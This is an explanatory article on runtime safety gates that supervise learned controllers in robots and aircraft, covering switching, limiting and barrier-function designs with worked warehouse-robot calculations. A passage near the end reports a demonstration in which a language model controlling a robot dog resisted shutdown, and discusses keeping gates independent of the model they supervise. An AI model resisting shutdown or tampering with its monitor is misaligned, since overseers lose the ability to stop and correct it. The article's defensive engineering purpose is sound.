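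Boeing already had a more restricted version of MCAS in the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, and most of the limits in the redesigned 737 MAX resemble the tanker's.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time | Two, and MCAS rejects readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | One movement per activation | Repeated movements | One movement per high-angle event |
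| Size of movement | Limited, so that pilots can counteract it more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, wherever the stabiliser already is | Stops while the pilots still have enough elevator control |
| How pilots overcome it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure | The control column alone is enough |

For the redesign, the FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. While checking this, Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that would still have required the pilots to respond in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and automatically stops erroneous stabiliser commands.

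## How does a separate safety gate work?

In each control cycle, a separate safety gate receives the proposed command and a measurement of the machine's state, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. It then outputs the command that the actuators carry out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives such a gate two goals. The first priority is to keep the machine safe, and the second is to stay as close to the proposed command as safety allows.

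The gate's calculation depends only on the robot's brakes, its speed and the distances around it, so the warehouse company could retrain the camera model every week without verifying the gate again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a gate adds to the evidence for safety but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the component it supervises.

Engineers build gates in three main ways. A gate can switch to a simpler controller, limit every command to a fixed range, or correct a command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. For each, engineers first have to work out how late the gate can act and still keep the machine safe.

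### The recoverable region

The gate has to act while the machine is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can prevent harm. If it waits for a violation, it may be too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash.

For the warehouse robot, the fallback is to brake. At a speed of v, the robot travels 0.1v metres before the brakes respond and v²/(2 × 2), or v²/4, metres while they slow it down. From 1.5 m/s, that is 0.15 + 0.5625 = 0.71 metres. If the robot must stop at least 0.2 metres from a pallet, it is in the recoverable region as long as the gap d satisfies

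d ≥ 0.2 + 0.1v + v²/4.

With a gap of 0.5 metres, the robot has 0.3 metres to stop, and solving the equation gives a maximum speed of about 0.91 m/s.

The required distance is much larger when a person is walking towards the robot. The robot takes 0.1 + 1.5/2 = 0.85 seconds to stop from top speed, and someone approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.36 metres in that time. Adding the robot's stopping distance of 0.71 metres and the margin gives about 2.27 metres, most of which is the distance the person walks.

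| Gap | Highest recoverable speed, fixed obstacle | Highest recoverable speed, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.91 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.5 m/s (top speed) | 0.61 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| 2.27 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The calculation ensures only that the robot has stopped before a person reaches it, so someone who keeps walking will still bump into it. It also can't prevent a collision when someone steps out from behind a rack one metre in front of a robot at top speed, because that state is already outside the region. The robot would still be moving at about 1 m/s when it hit them. The robot can avoid this only by slowing down before blind corners.

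Engineers work out a formula like this one in advance, as an explicit description of the region. For more complicated machines, the gate can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle and check that it ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach. It copes better with changing surroundings, but small errors grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. The safe ending depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can stop, while an aeroplane might fly in a circle and a spacecraft might enter an orbit that keeps it clear of others.

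### Switching to a fallback controller

The switching design is called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered more than two decades ago. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the layer that protects a machine while it runs.

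In the warehouse, the planner might propose continuing at 1.5 m/s, based on the camera model's detections. The monitor predicts where the robot and any nearby people will be at the next check if that command goes ahead, then tests whether the fallback controller could still stop the robot from there. If it could, the planner's command goes to the wheels. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller brakes.

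The prediction matters because the gap keeps shrinking between checks. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and a person is 2.4 metres away. The robot needs 2.27 metres to stop, so it can brake in time if it starts now. But the two are closing at 3.1 m/s, so by the next check the gap would be 2.09 metres and braking would come too late. The monitor therefore has to intervene at any gap below about 2.58 metres.

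The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it does so as soon as the robot is back in the recoverable region, control can switch back and forth rapidly, which is called chatter. For example, when a robot approaches a pallet, brief braking shortens its stopping distance, so the monitor returns control to the planner. The planner then accelerates, and the monitor brakes again. Chatter wears out actuators and makes the robot lurch. One solution is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Another is latching, which keeps the fallback controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a technician's approval.

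The best-known gate of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters, supervises human pilots. Its only recovery manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. It continually predicts the path of that manoeuvre and takes over when the path would come too close to the terrain. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight in May 2016 on which a student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive.

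### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes switching gates built for two machines driven by neural networks. In both, a hypervisor divides one chip into two isolated domains. The network runs in one domain under Linux. The monitor and the fallback controller run in the other, and only that domain is connected to the motors. The network can send proposed commands through a controlled channel, but it can't drive the motors directly.

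The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the rod balanced upright, so cutting the power does not put the machine in a safe state. The fallback was a conventional controller that restores balance if the rod hasn't tipped too far.

Nobody can write down the exact set of states from which the fallback controller succeeds, so Nesti and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid inside that set. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds, measured from the balanced position, and a 4 × 4 matrix P determines the ellipsoid's shape. The value of xᵀPx is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor switches to the fallback controller when this value reaches 1 and lets the network resume only when it falls below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds provides the hysteresis that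 prevents chatter.

When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which restored balance, and the network took over again. The monitor also checks that fresh commands keep arriving, because Linux does not guarantee when a program will run. Across 10,000 measurements, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the limit of 4. The monitor's own calculations took less than 0.004 milliseconds.

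Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires it, since a single bad command could move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which it can't recover. They accepted this risk because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

The second machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, which had to drive along a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. Its network steered using three distances from a laser scanner and normally drove at up to 1 m/s. The camera only recognised a QR code at the end of the course. The gate used the same laser distances and divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and one in the middle zone capped it at 1 m/s. An obstacle in the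 inner zone stopped the rover until an operator acknowledged it.

Nesti and colleagues first drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed to check that the zones left enough room for braking. Next, they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the gate triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. Finally, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's output, so it could request 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The gate repeatedly limited its speed, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

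The attack test also revealed a weakness in the safety argument. The zones at the rover's sides were smaller than the one in front, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues considered the smaller zones safe because the network could not request more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover didn't hit a wall in this run, but the size of a gate's zones should not depend on the component it supervises working correctly.

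### Several fallback controllers, and an inaccurate model

A gate with only one fallback controller has to intervene early in situations that controller handles poorly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a delivery robot two fallback controllers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The slower one can recover from more situations, and the faster one returns the robot to its path sooner. The monitor accepts a proposed command if at least one controller could recover from the predicted state, and it can switch between them during a recovery.

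The robot had the same top speed as the warehouse robot, 1.5 m/s, and had to stay within one metre of its path. A laptop needed about 100 minutes to calculate the recoverable region of each fallback controller in advance. As a result, the check on the robot took only 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds.

Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the regions. In each of 1,000 runs per set-up, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor predicted only one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallback controllers available, the monitor intervened at an average deviation of 0.44 metres. With only one, the average was 0.41 or 0.39 metres, depending on the controller, so having both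 let the robot deviate slightly further before the monitor intervened.

The same gate failed on the real robot. The equations left out wheel slip and delays in the motors, so the robot was often beyond recovery by the time the monitor reacted. Jäger and colleagues repeated the tests with longer predictions. Adding up their results for three curves, with each fallback controller alone and with both together, gives:

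| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Interventions | Times the robot left the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the equations, but the equations did not fully describe the robot. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier, which leaves a margin for whatever the equations omit. All three failures at 0.5 seconds occurred with both fallback controllers available, and Jäger and colleagues traced failures to moments when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. This design gave the main controller more freedom but left less room for error.

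In the last test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an outdoor course three times. The monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the course. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, which was not one of the values used in the earlier tests. Of those values, only 0.75 seconds had worked in every test.

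The warehouse gate is just as sensitive to a wrong assumption. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s². A gate set for 2 m/s² lets the robot approach a pallet at top speed until the gap is 0.91 metres. On the wet floor, the robot needs about 1.28 metres to stop, so it hits the pallet at 0.85 m/s. Engineers should therefore measure braking with the heaviest load, worn tyres and the slipperiest floor the robot will encounter, and set the gate using the worst result.

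### Limiting commands to a fixed envelope

A limiting gate keeps every command within fixed limits, such as a maximum speed for the base, a maximum force for the gripper and a box-shaped space that the arm may not leave. It does this without a second controller. If the planner commands 2 m/s and the limit is 1.5 m/s, the gate sends 1.5 m/s to the wheels. The ISO/IEC TR 5469 report, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, mentions the name "safety cage" for this arrangement.

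This gate is the easiest to verify because it consists of a few comparisons that can run in the motor controller. A position limit also prevents a series of small steps from moving the arm outside its allowed area, however many commands it receives.

However, a fixed limit has to be strict enough for the most dangerous moment. If the warehouse robot's scanner can reliably detect the edge of a pallet only from 0.5 metres, the speed limit has to be 0.91 m/s everywhere. The robot would then take 33 seconds instead of 20 to travel 30 metres of empty aisle. The ISO/IEC report warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter and there is no longer any benefit in using it.

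Limits on commands also do not account for momentum. Suppose the arm reaches the edge of its box at 1 m/s and can decelerate at no more than 2 m/s². The gate blocks further outward commands, but the arm still travels 25 cm beyond the edge. Engineers can move the edge in by 25 cm, which wastes space whenever the arm is moving slowly, or make the limit depend on the arm's speed. The rover's zones are a simple version of the second approach, with limits that depend on distance.

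### Correcting commands with a control barrier function

A correcting gate changes a command only as much as safety requires. In each cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − uₚ‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x).

Here x is the state of the machine, uₚ is the command the learned component proposes, and u is the command the gate sends on. The expression ‖u − uₚ‖² measures how much the gate changes the command. The control barrier function h(x) measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the recoverable region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The term ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h would change if the gate sent command u, and α is a positive number that engineers choose.

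Far inside the region, h is large, so −α·h(x) is very negative and almost any command satisfies the condition. The margin can shrink only slowly near the edge, and it cannot shrink at all at the edge, where h is zero. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so a positive margin can shrink but never reaches zero. With α equal to 1 per second, the machine can lose at most 63% of its remaining margin in any one second.

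For many machines, finding the smallest change that makes a command safe is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, gave conditions under which the gate's commands vary smoothly with the state. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the smallest deviation as the standard choice but allows others. A designer might, for instance, prefer braking to swerving.

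Now suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a pallet and the command is an acceleration a. The gate first predicts the gap d and the speed v for 0.1 seconds ahead, when the new command will take effect. The margin is the gap that would remain after full braking, minus 0.2 metres:

h = d − 0.2 − v²/4.

The gap shrinks by v metres per second, and v²/4 changes at a rate of va/2, so ḣ = −v − va/2. Inserting this into the condition and solving for a gives

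a ≤ 2αh/v − 2.

When h is zero, this requires a ≤ −2, which is full braking. When h is larger, gentler braking is enough. Suppose the robot comes around a corner at 1.5 m/s, the predicted gap to the pallet is 1.5 metres and the planner wants to keep the speed constant (a = 0). The margin h is then about 0.74 metres, and what the gate does depends on α:

| α (per second) | What the gate does at a gap of 1.5 m | Gap at which it starts to slow the robot from top speed |
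|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Brakes at 1.51 m/s² | 3.76 m |
| 1 | Brakes at 1.02 m/s² | 2.26 m |
| 3 | Leaves the planner's command unchanged | 1.26 m |

A switching gate would do nothing until the predicted gap was about 0.76 metres, then brake as hard as possible. A correcting gate with a low α brakes earlier and more gently, which is easier on the cargo but interferes with the planner more often. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to add this adjustment to gates that would otherwise intervene only at the edge of the region.

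Sometimes the optimisation problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits that can cause this. For example, the warehouse robot has to brake at 2 m/s² at the edge of the region, but it can't brake that hard on a wet floor. Two safety conditions can also conflict, for example if a pallet ahead requires the robot to brake while a forklift approaching from behind requires it to speed up. The designers have to decide in advance what the gate does in such cases, and full braking by a fallback controller is a common-sense choice for this robot.

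A correcting gate can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the planner always aims straight at a shelf behind the pallet, the smallest safe correction to "drive forward" is to stand still, so the robot waits in front of the pallet indefinitely. Control theorists call this an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses it along with the related problems of unbounded trajectories and endless loops.

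Hobbs and colleagues say this design avoids chatter because the command changes gradually as the machine nears the edge, but Jäger and colleagues name chatter as one of its main drawbacks because small fluctuations near the edge can switch the safety condition on and off. Both can be right, since measurement noise can make the command fluctuate even when the formula is smooth. At 0.3 m/s with α equal to 3, a 5 cm error in the measured gap changes the warehouse robot's permitted acceleration by 1 m/s². Filtering the measurements or lowering α reduces the jitter, but filtering adds delay and a lower α makes the gate more cautious.

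### Overcautious regions

Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable region, so they use a smaller one that they can prove is safe, such as the pendulum's ellipsoid. The gate then intervenes unnecessarily in every recoverable state they leave out, and people lose patience with that. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said during the development of Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

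The developers of Auto GCAS therefore measured what pilots consider too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A warehouse company could similarly record when experienced drivers brake for people and pallets.

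A gate is also overcautious when it lacks information. If the warehouse gate can't distinguish a person from a pallet, it has to treat every object as a person who might walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Half a metre from a pallet, it would then limit the robot to 0.15 m/s instead of 0.91 m/s. Better perception would help, but it usually comes from the learned components that the gate is meant to guard against.

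### Gates for perception

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem for self-driving cars. They started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which adds a second detector to catch obstacles that a learned detector misses. The second detector applies conventional geometry to laser measurements, and engineers can prove that it finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If it finds a critical obstacle that the learned detector missed, the gate brings the car to a full stop.

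The second detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car also stops for harmless ones. Synergistic Simplex lets the gate use the lane boundaries the learned system found. The gate then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs per system and situation, and made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system on its own crashed every time, while both gates prevented every crash. When it was in a neighbouring lane, nobody crashed, but the gates differed in how often the car completed its route:

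| System | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a second addition, the gate sends the missed obstacle to the planner, which can then look for another route before the gate brakes. Bansal and colleagues tested this separately, in a different simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner reacts before the car reaches the braking zone.

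The drawback is that the gate now depends on a learned output. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, and their guarantee never covered that case. But their analysis shows that the risk rises if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the gate half the time. If both detectors fail, their formulas give a crash probability of 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no gate. The detectors also use the same sensor data, so one bad input could disturb both.

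### Sensor errors

Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors work and that obstacles don't move, although their guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. Few warehouses meet either condition. Every gate described here calculates from measurements, so a wrong distance gives a wrong answer even if the calculation is correct.

Engineers can allow for small errors by subtracting the largest plausible error from every measured gap. If the warehouse robot's scanner can be wrong by 5 cm, the gate should treat 2.30 metres as 2.25 and brake for an approaching person. Larger errors need a different remedy, such as a second kind of sensor. If the wheels lock and the robot slides, a sensor that counts wheel turns gives a speed of zero, and the gate treats the robot as stopped. A sensor that measures acceleration can reveal the error.

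When a sensor fails completely, the right response depends on the machine. The warehouse robot should stop if the scanner sends no data. Auto GCAS instead stays inactive if a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation system might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

### Commands that are safe but wrong

A gate prevents only the harm its region describes. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route it did not have enough fuel to finish. These commands did not necessarily lead to a collision.

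Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44% of the time without a gate. A Simplex gate that checked only for driving hazards did not improve this figure and detected none of the mission faults. Tsai and Hariri then built a gate that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission. It detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%. The share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%.

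The warehouse robot could likewise drive into the forbidden loading bay while keeping a safe distance from every person and pallet. To prevent that, engineers must give the gate a map of the bay and a reliable measurement of the robot's position. Each rule they add gives them more to verify, and the gate is easiest to trust when it is simple.

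## Why keep the gate separate, and how much power should it have?

The safety argument for a separate gate has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers can't fully verify the learned component.
2. They can verify a small gate.
3. Every command passes through the gate before it reaches the actuators.
4. The gate doesn't fail for the same reasons as the learned component.
5. The machine's safety therefore rests mainly on the gate, which engineers have good evidence for.

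The argument works for some robots and not for others, because any of the four premises can be false.

### Verifying a planner and verifying a gate

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software always meets its specification. Zheng and colleagues report that applying it directly to large foundation models raises severe problems of scale and specification. The specification is hard to write because a safety requirement concerns objects and distances, such as "stay 0.2 metres from people", while the network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which pixels show a person. Researchers have built some provably safe neural controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues say these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) therefore describes run-time gates as the most likely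 near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

The alternative to a separate gate is to test the planner until the evidence is strong enough. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system runs for n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour. To show that the warehouse planner issues at most one hazardous command per million hours, the company would need three million hours of driving without a hazardous command. A single robot driving nonstop would take about 340 years, and the count would restart whenever someone retrained the model.

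The gate needs far less testing, because engineers can stage the situations in which it has to act. To show that it misses at most one hazardous command in 1,000, they need to stage about 3,000 such commands without a miss. At one a minute, that is 50 hours of testing. The F-16's Auto GCAS went through tests of this kind. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the same calculation, its failure rate was below about one in 560, provided the test dives resembled the ones pilots get into by accident.

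Hobbs and colleagues ask what checks the gate itself. A second gate could, but it would need checking too. The usual solution is to make the switching logic and the recovery action simple enough for engineers to verify directly.

Even then, a proof holds only while its assumptions do, as the delivery robot with slipping wheels showed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists ways an argument for a monitor can fail, including coding mistakes and monitors that go out of date as sensors degrade or the surroundings change. A proof from last year may not hold for a robot whose brakes have since worn, so the company has to keep measuring the quantities the proof depends on.

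### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose the warehouse planner issues one hazardous command per 1,000 hours, and the gate misses one hazardous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, hazardous commands get through at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have one such event every two years on average.

Now suppose that 5% of the hazardous commands have a cause that also blinds the gate, such as dust that hides a person from both. This is a common-cause failure, and the gate stops none of those commands. If h is the rate of hazardous commands, s the share that the gate cannot catch and m the probability that it misses one of the others, the rate at which they get through is

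h × [s + (1 − s) × m] = 10⁻³ × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

That is about 50 times the earlier rate, and the same fleet would have about 25 events a year. The table gives the number of hazardous commands that get through per million hours:

| Share the gate cannot catch | Gate misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Gate misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.1 |
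| 1% | 11 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 51 | 50.1 |

With a 5% share, making the gate ten times as reliable barely lowers the rate. Even a 0.1% share doubles the rate for the ordinary gate. The money is better spent on removing shared causes, at least until they are about as rare as the gate's own misses.

Nobody is likely to measure this share directly. At one hazardous command per 1,000 hours, collecting 100 of them would take about 100,000 hours, and a 5% share would be only five. Engineers have to search the design for shared causes instead.

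Gates protect only against the hazards their designers listed, which is a common objection to them. If 5% of hazardous commands involve a hazard that nobody listed, the gate also misses all of those, and the same formula again gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Designers can miss fewer hazards by describing them physically. A gate that brakes for any solid object in the robot's path doesn't need separate rules for children, ladders or people carrying boxes. However, it will also brake for some harmless objects, such as a hanging strip of plastic, and it won't protect against other kinds of hazard, such as a leaking crate.

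### What has to be separate

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains how the IEC 61508 standard applies to a monitor for a learned component. The monitor and the learned component must be sufficiently independent, so engineers have to analyse common-cause failures and cascading failures, where a fault in one part causes the other to fail, and remove their causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, but the monitor has to meet the reliability target that would otherwise have applied to the learned component.

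If the warehouse robot's gate uses the planner's camera, one smear on the lens hides a person from both. The gate needs its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner. Thick dust can blind both a camera and a scanner, so a contact strip on the bumper is a useful last resort at low speed. Engineers also have to check the connections between the sensors and the gate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns of Byzantine failures there, in which a faulty part sends different information to different receivers. The gate might then receive data showing a clear aisle while the diagnostic screen shows a person in it.

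The neural network and the monitor may also share a processor. In the pendulum and rover that Nesti and colleagues built, both run on one chip. Their hypervisor reserves memory bandwidth and divides up the cache so that the network interferes less with the monitor. They prefer one chip because a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption, which some machines can't accommodate. Their design protects the monitor when the network's software crashes, runs late or is taken over by an attacker. It can't protect against a fault in the chip itself, and an error in the hypervisor could affect both the network and the monitor.

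Sharing a power supply is also risky, because the battery voltage may dip and restart the gate's processor when the planner's computer starts a heavy calculation. A separate supply prevents this. The gate should also send the motor controller a signal many times a second, and springs should close the brakes if the signal or the power disappears. On a wheeled robot, this turns many common-cause failures into false stops.

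The learned component must also be unable to change the gate's limits, program or off switch. In Palisade Research's 2026 demonstration, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted shutdown, so a stop must not depend on the model it stops. The planner doesn't need write access even to tighten the limits, because it can command a lower speed. An authorised engineer should make any changes in a signed file while the robot is standing still.

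None of this helps if a command can bypass the gate. The safest wiring connects only the gate's processor to the motor drives. Typical bypasses are a joystick socket for maintenance and a spare port on a drive. Engineers can find others with the lifted-wheel test by switching the gate off and sending commands from every other computer on the robot.

### How much the gate may do

The warehouse gate may slow the robot, stop it or hand control to the fallback controller. It doesn't choose destinations, plan routes or decide which order to fetch first. If it could steer the robot freely around obstacles, it would need information about what was beside and behind the robot as well as in front, and it would in effect be a second planner, as hard to verify as the first.

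Limiting the gate's power also limits the damage when the gate is wrong. MCAS showed that an automatic function with too much authority can itself become the hazard. If the gate can only slow or stop a robot that is safe at rest, the worst it can actively do is stop the robot for no reason, so it is a good final checker in the chain. The gate can still fail to act, but the calculation above already includes those misses.

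Critics also object, correctly, that a gate makes the machine more complicated, since it adds a sensor, a processor, wiring and new interactions. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable if designers handle it badly. In tests on a vision system for landing aircraft, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that combining different kinds of monitor gave nearly the sum of their separate safety gains, but each additional monitor made the system available less often. On the warehouse robot, three monitors that each cause a false stop every 50 hours would together cause one about every 17 hours. A new monitor is worth adding only if it catches enough hazardous commands that the others miss.

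Some machines need a gate with more power than others. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the introduction to an open-source version for civilian aircraft, explains that Auto GCAS needs only one pull-up manoeuvre in a fighter because the engines are strong. Transport and light aircraft climb poorly but can usually turn quickly, so their gates need at least three manoeuvres, which are climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right. The additional manoeuvres give the gate more power over the aircraft, but it still does not choose the destination.

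A gate can also take partial control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. A number λ sets the mixture and rises smoothly as the aircraft approaches a limit. At λ = 0 the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 the backup manoeuvre does.

The gate was tested on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. It had to limit g-force, altitude and where the aircraft could fly. A human pilot gave the commands and sometimes deliberately tried to break a limit, but the gate enforced every limit. Mixing two commands isn't safe in itself, since a robot that averages a left turn and a right turn around a pallet would hit the pallet. The method works because the backup manoeuvre can take over completely before the aircraft leaves the recoverable region.

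### When stopping is dangerous

Spring-loaded brakes are a good way to handle a gate failure only if the machine is safe when stopped. An aeroplane can't safely stop in flight, so its gate has to keep flying it.

A humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls over when its motors lose power, and it can hit anyone standing within about one robot's height of it. The gate can cancel the task, but a fallback controller has to keep the robot balanced, as one does for Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, and then lower it to a stable position, for example by kneeling.

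This makes separation much harder. A power failure on the wheeled robot closes the brakes and does little harm, but the same failure on the humanoid makes it fall. The fallback controller works only if its power supply, balance sensors and enough of the joints survive the fault that triggered it. It is also more complicated than a program that applies the brakes, so it is less certain that engineers can verify the gate. Until they have done so, keeping people beyond the distance the robot could fall protects them more dependably than its software does.

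A load can make hard braking unsafe even for a robot on wheels. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a heavy crate high on its arm, which raises the combined centre of gravity to 1.2 metres above the floor, 0.2 metres behind the front wheels. The robot begins to tip forward if it brakes harder than 9.81 × 0.2/1.2 ≈ 1.6 m/s². Its normal emergency braking, at 2 m/s², would throw the crate towards the person in its path. The gate therefore has to brake more gently, say at 1.5 m/s², and the stopping distance from top speed grows from 0.71 to 0.90 metres. The gate also needs a reliable signal that the arm is loaded, and should treat the arm as loaded if that signal is missing. The gripper has to stay closed without power so that the robot doesn't drop the crate after stopping.

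If the arm pins someone's hand, a technician needs a way to free it by moving the arm while holding down a button, with low limits on speed and force. This control is an exception to the gate's normal rules, so it should be physically separate from anything the planner can reach.

### The ordered rules of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but its designers had to decide how readily a gate should intervene when a wrong intervention could kill the pilot. They gave it three requirements in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

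The system exists to prevent collisions, but that is its lowest priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with pilots. Shapiro explains that doing no harm means the system must not cause a loss of controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. Not interfering means pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.

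FAA VAIL Project explains this order. Doing no harm comes first, so the system stays inactive when its sensors can't be trusted. Not interfering with pilots comes next because they would otherwise switch the system off, and because unnecessary pull-ups can distract or disorient them.

A gate with these priorities can still be very effective. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those, which implies that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 fatalities. The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will install it on its F-16s, and cites the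 head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division for the latest count of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin helped to develop Auto GCAS, so it is not a neutral source, but its count is close to the laboratory's.

The warehouse robot should not use this order. When Auto GCAS does nothing in an uncertain case, a trained pilot is normally flying, but if the warehouse gate does nothing, the robot is being driven by a component that nobody could verify.

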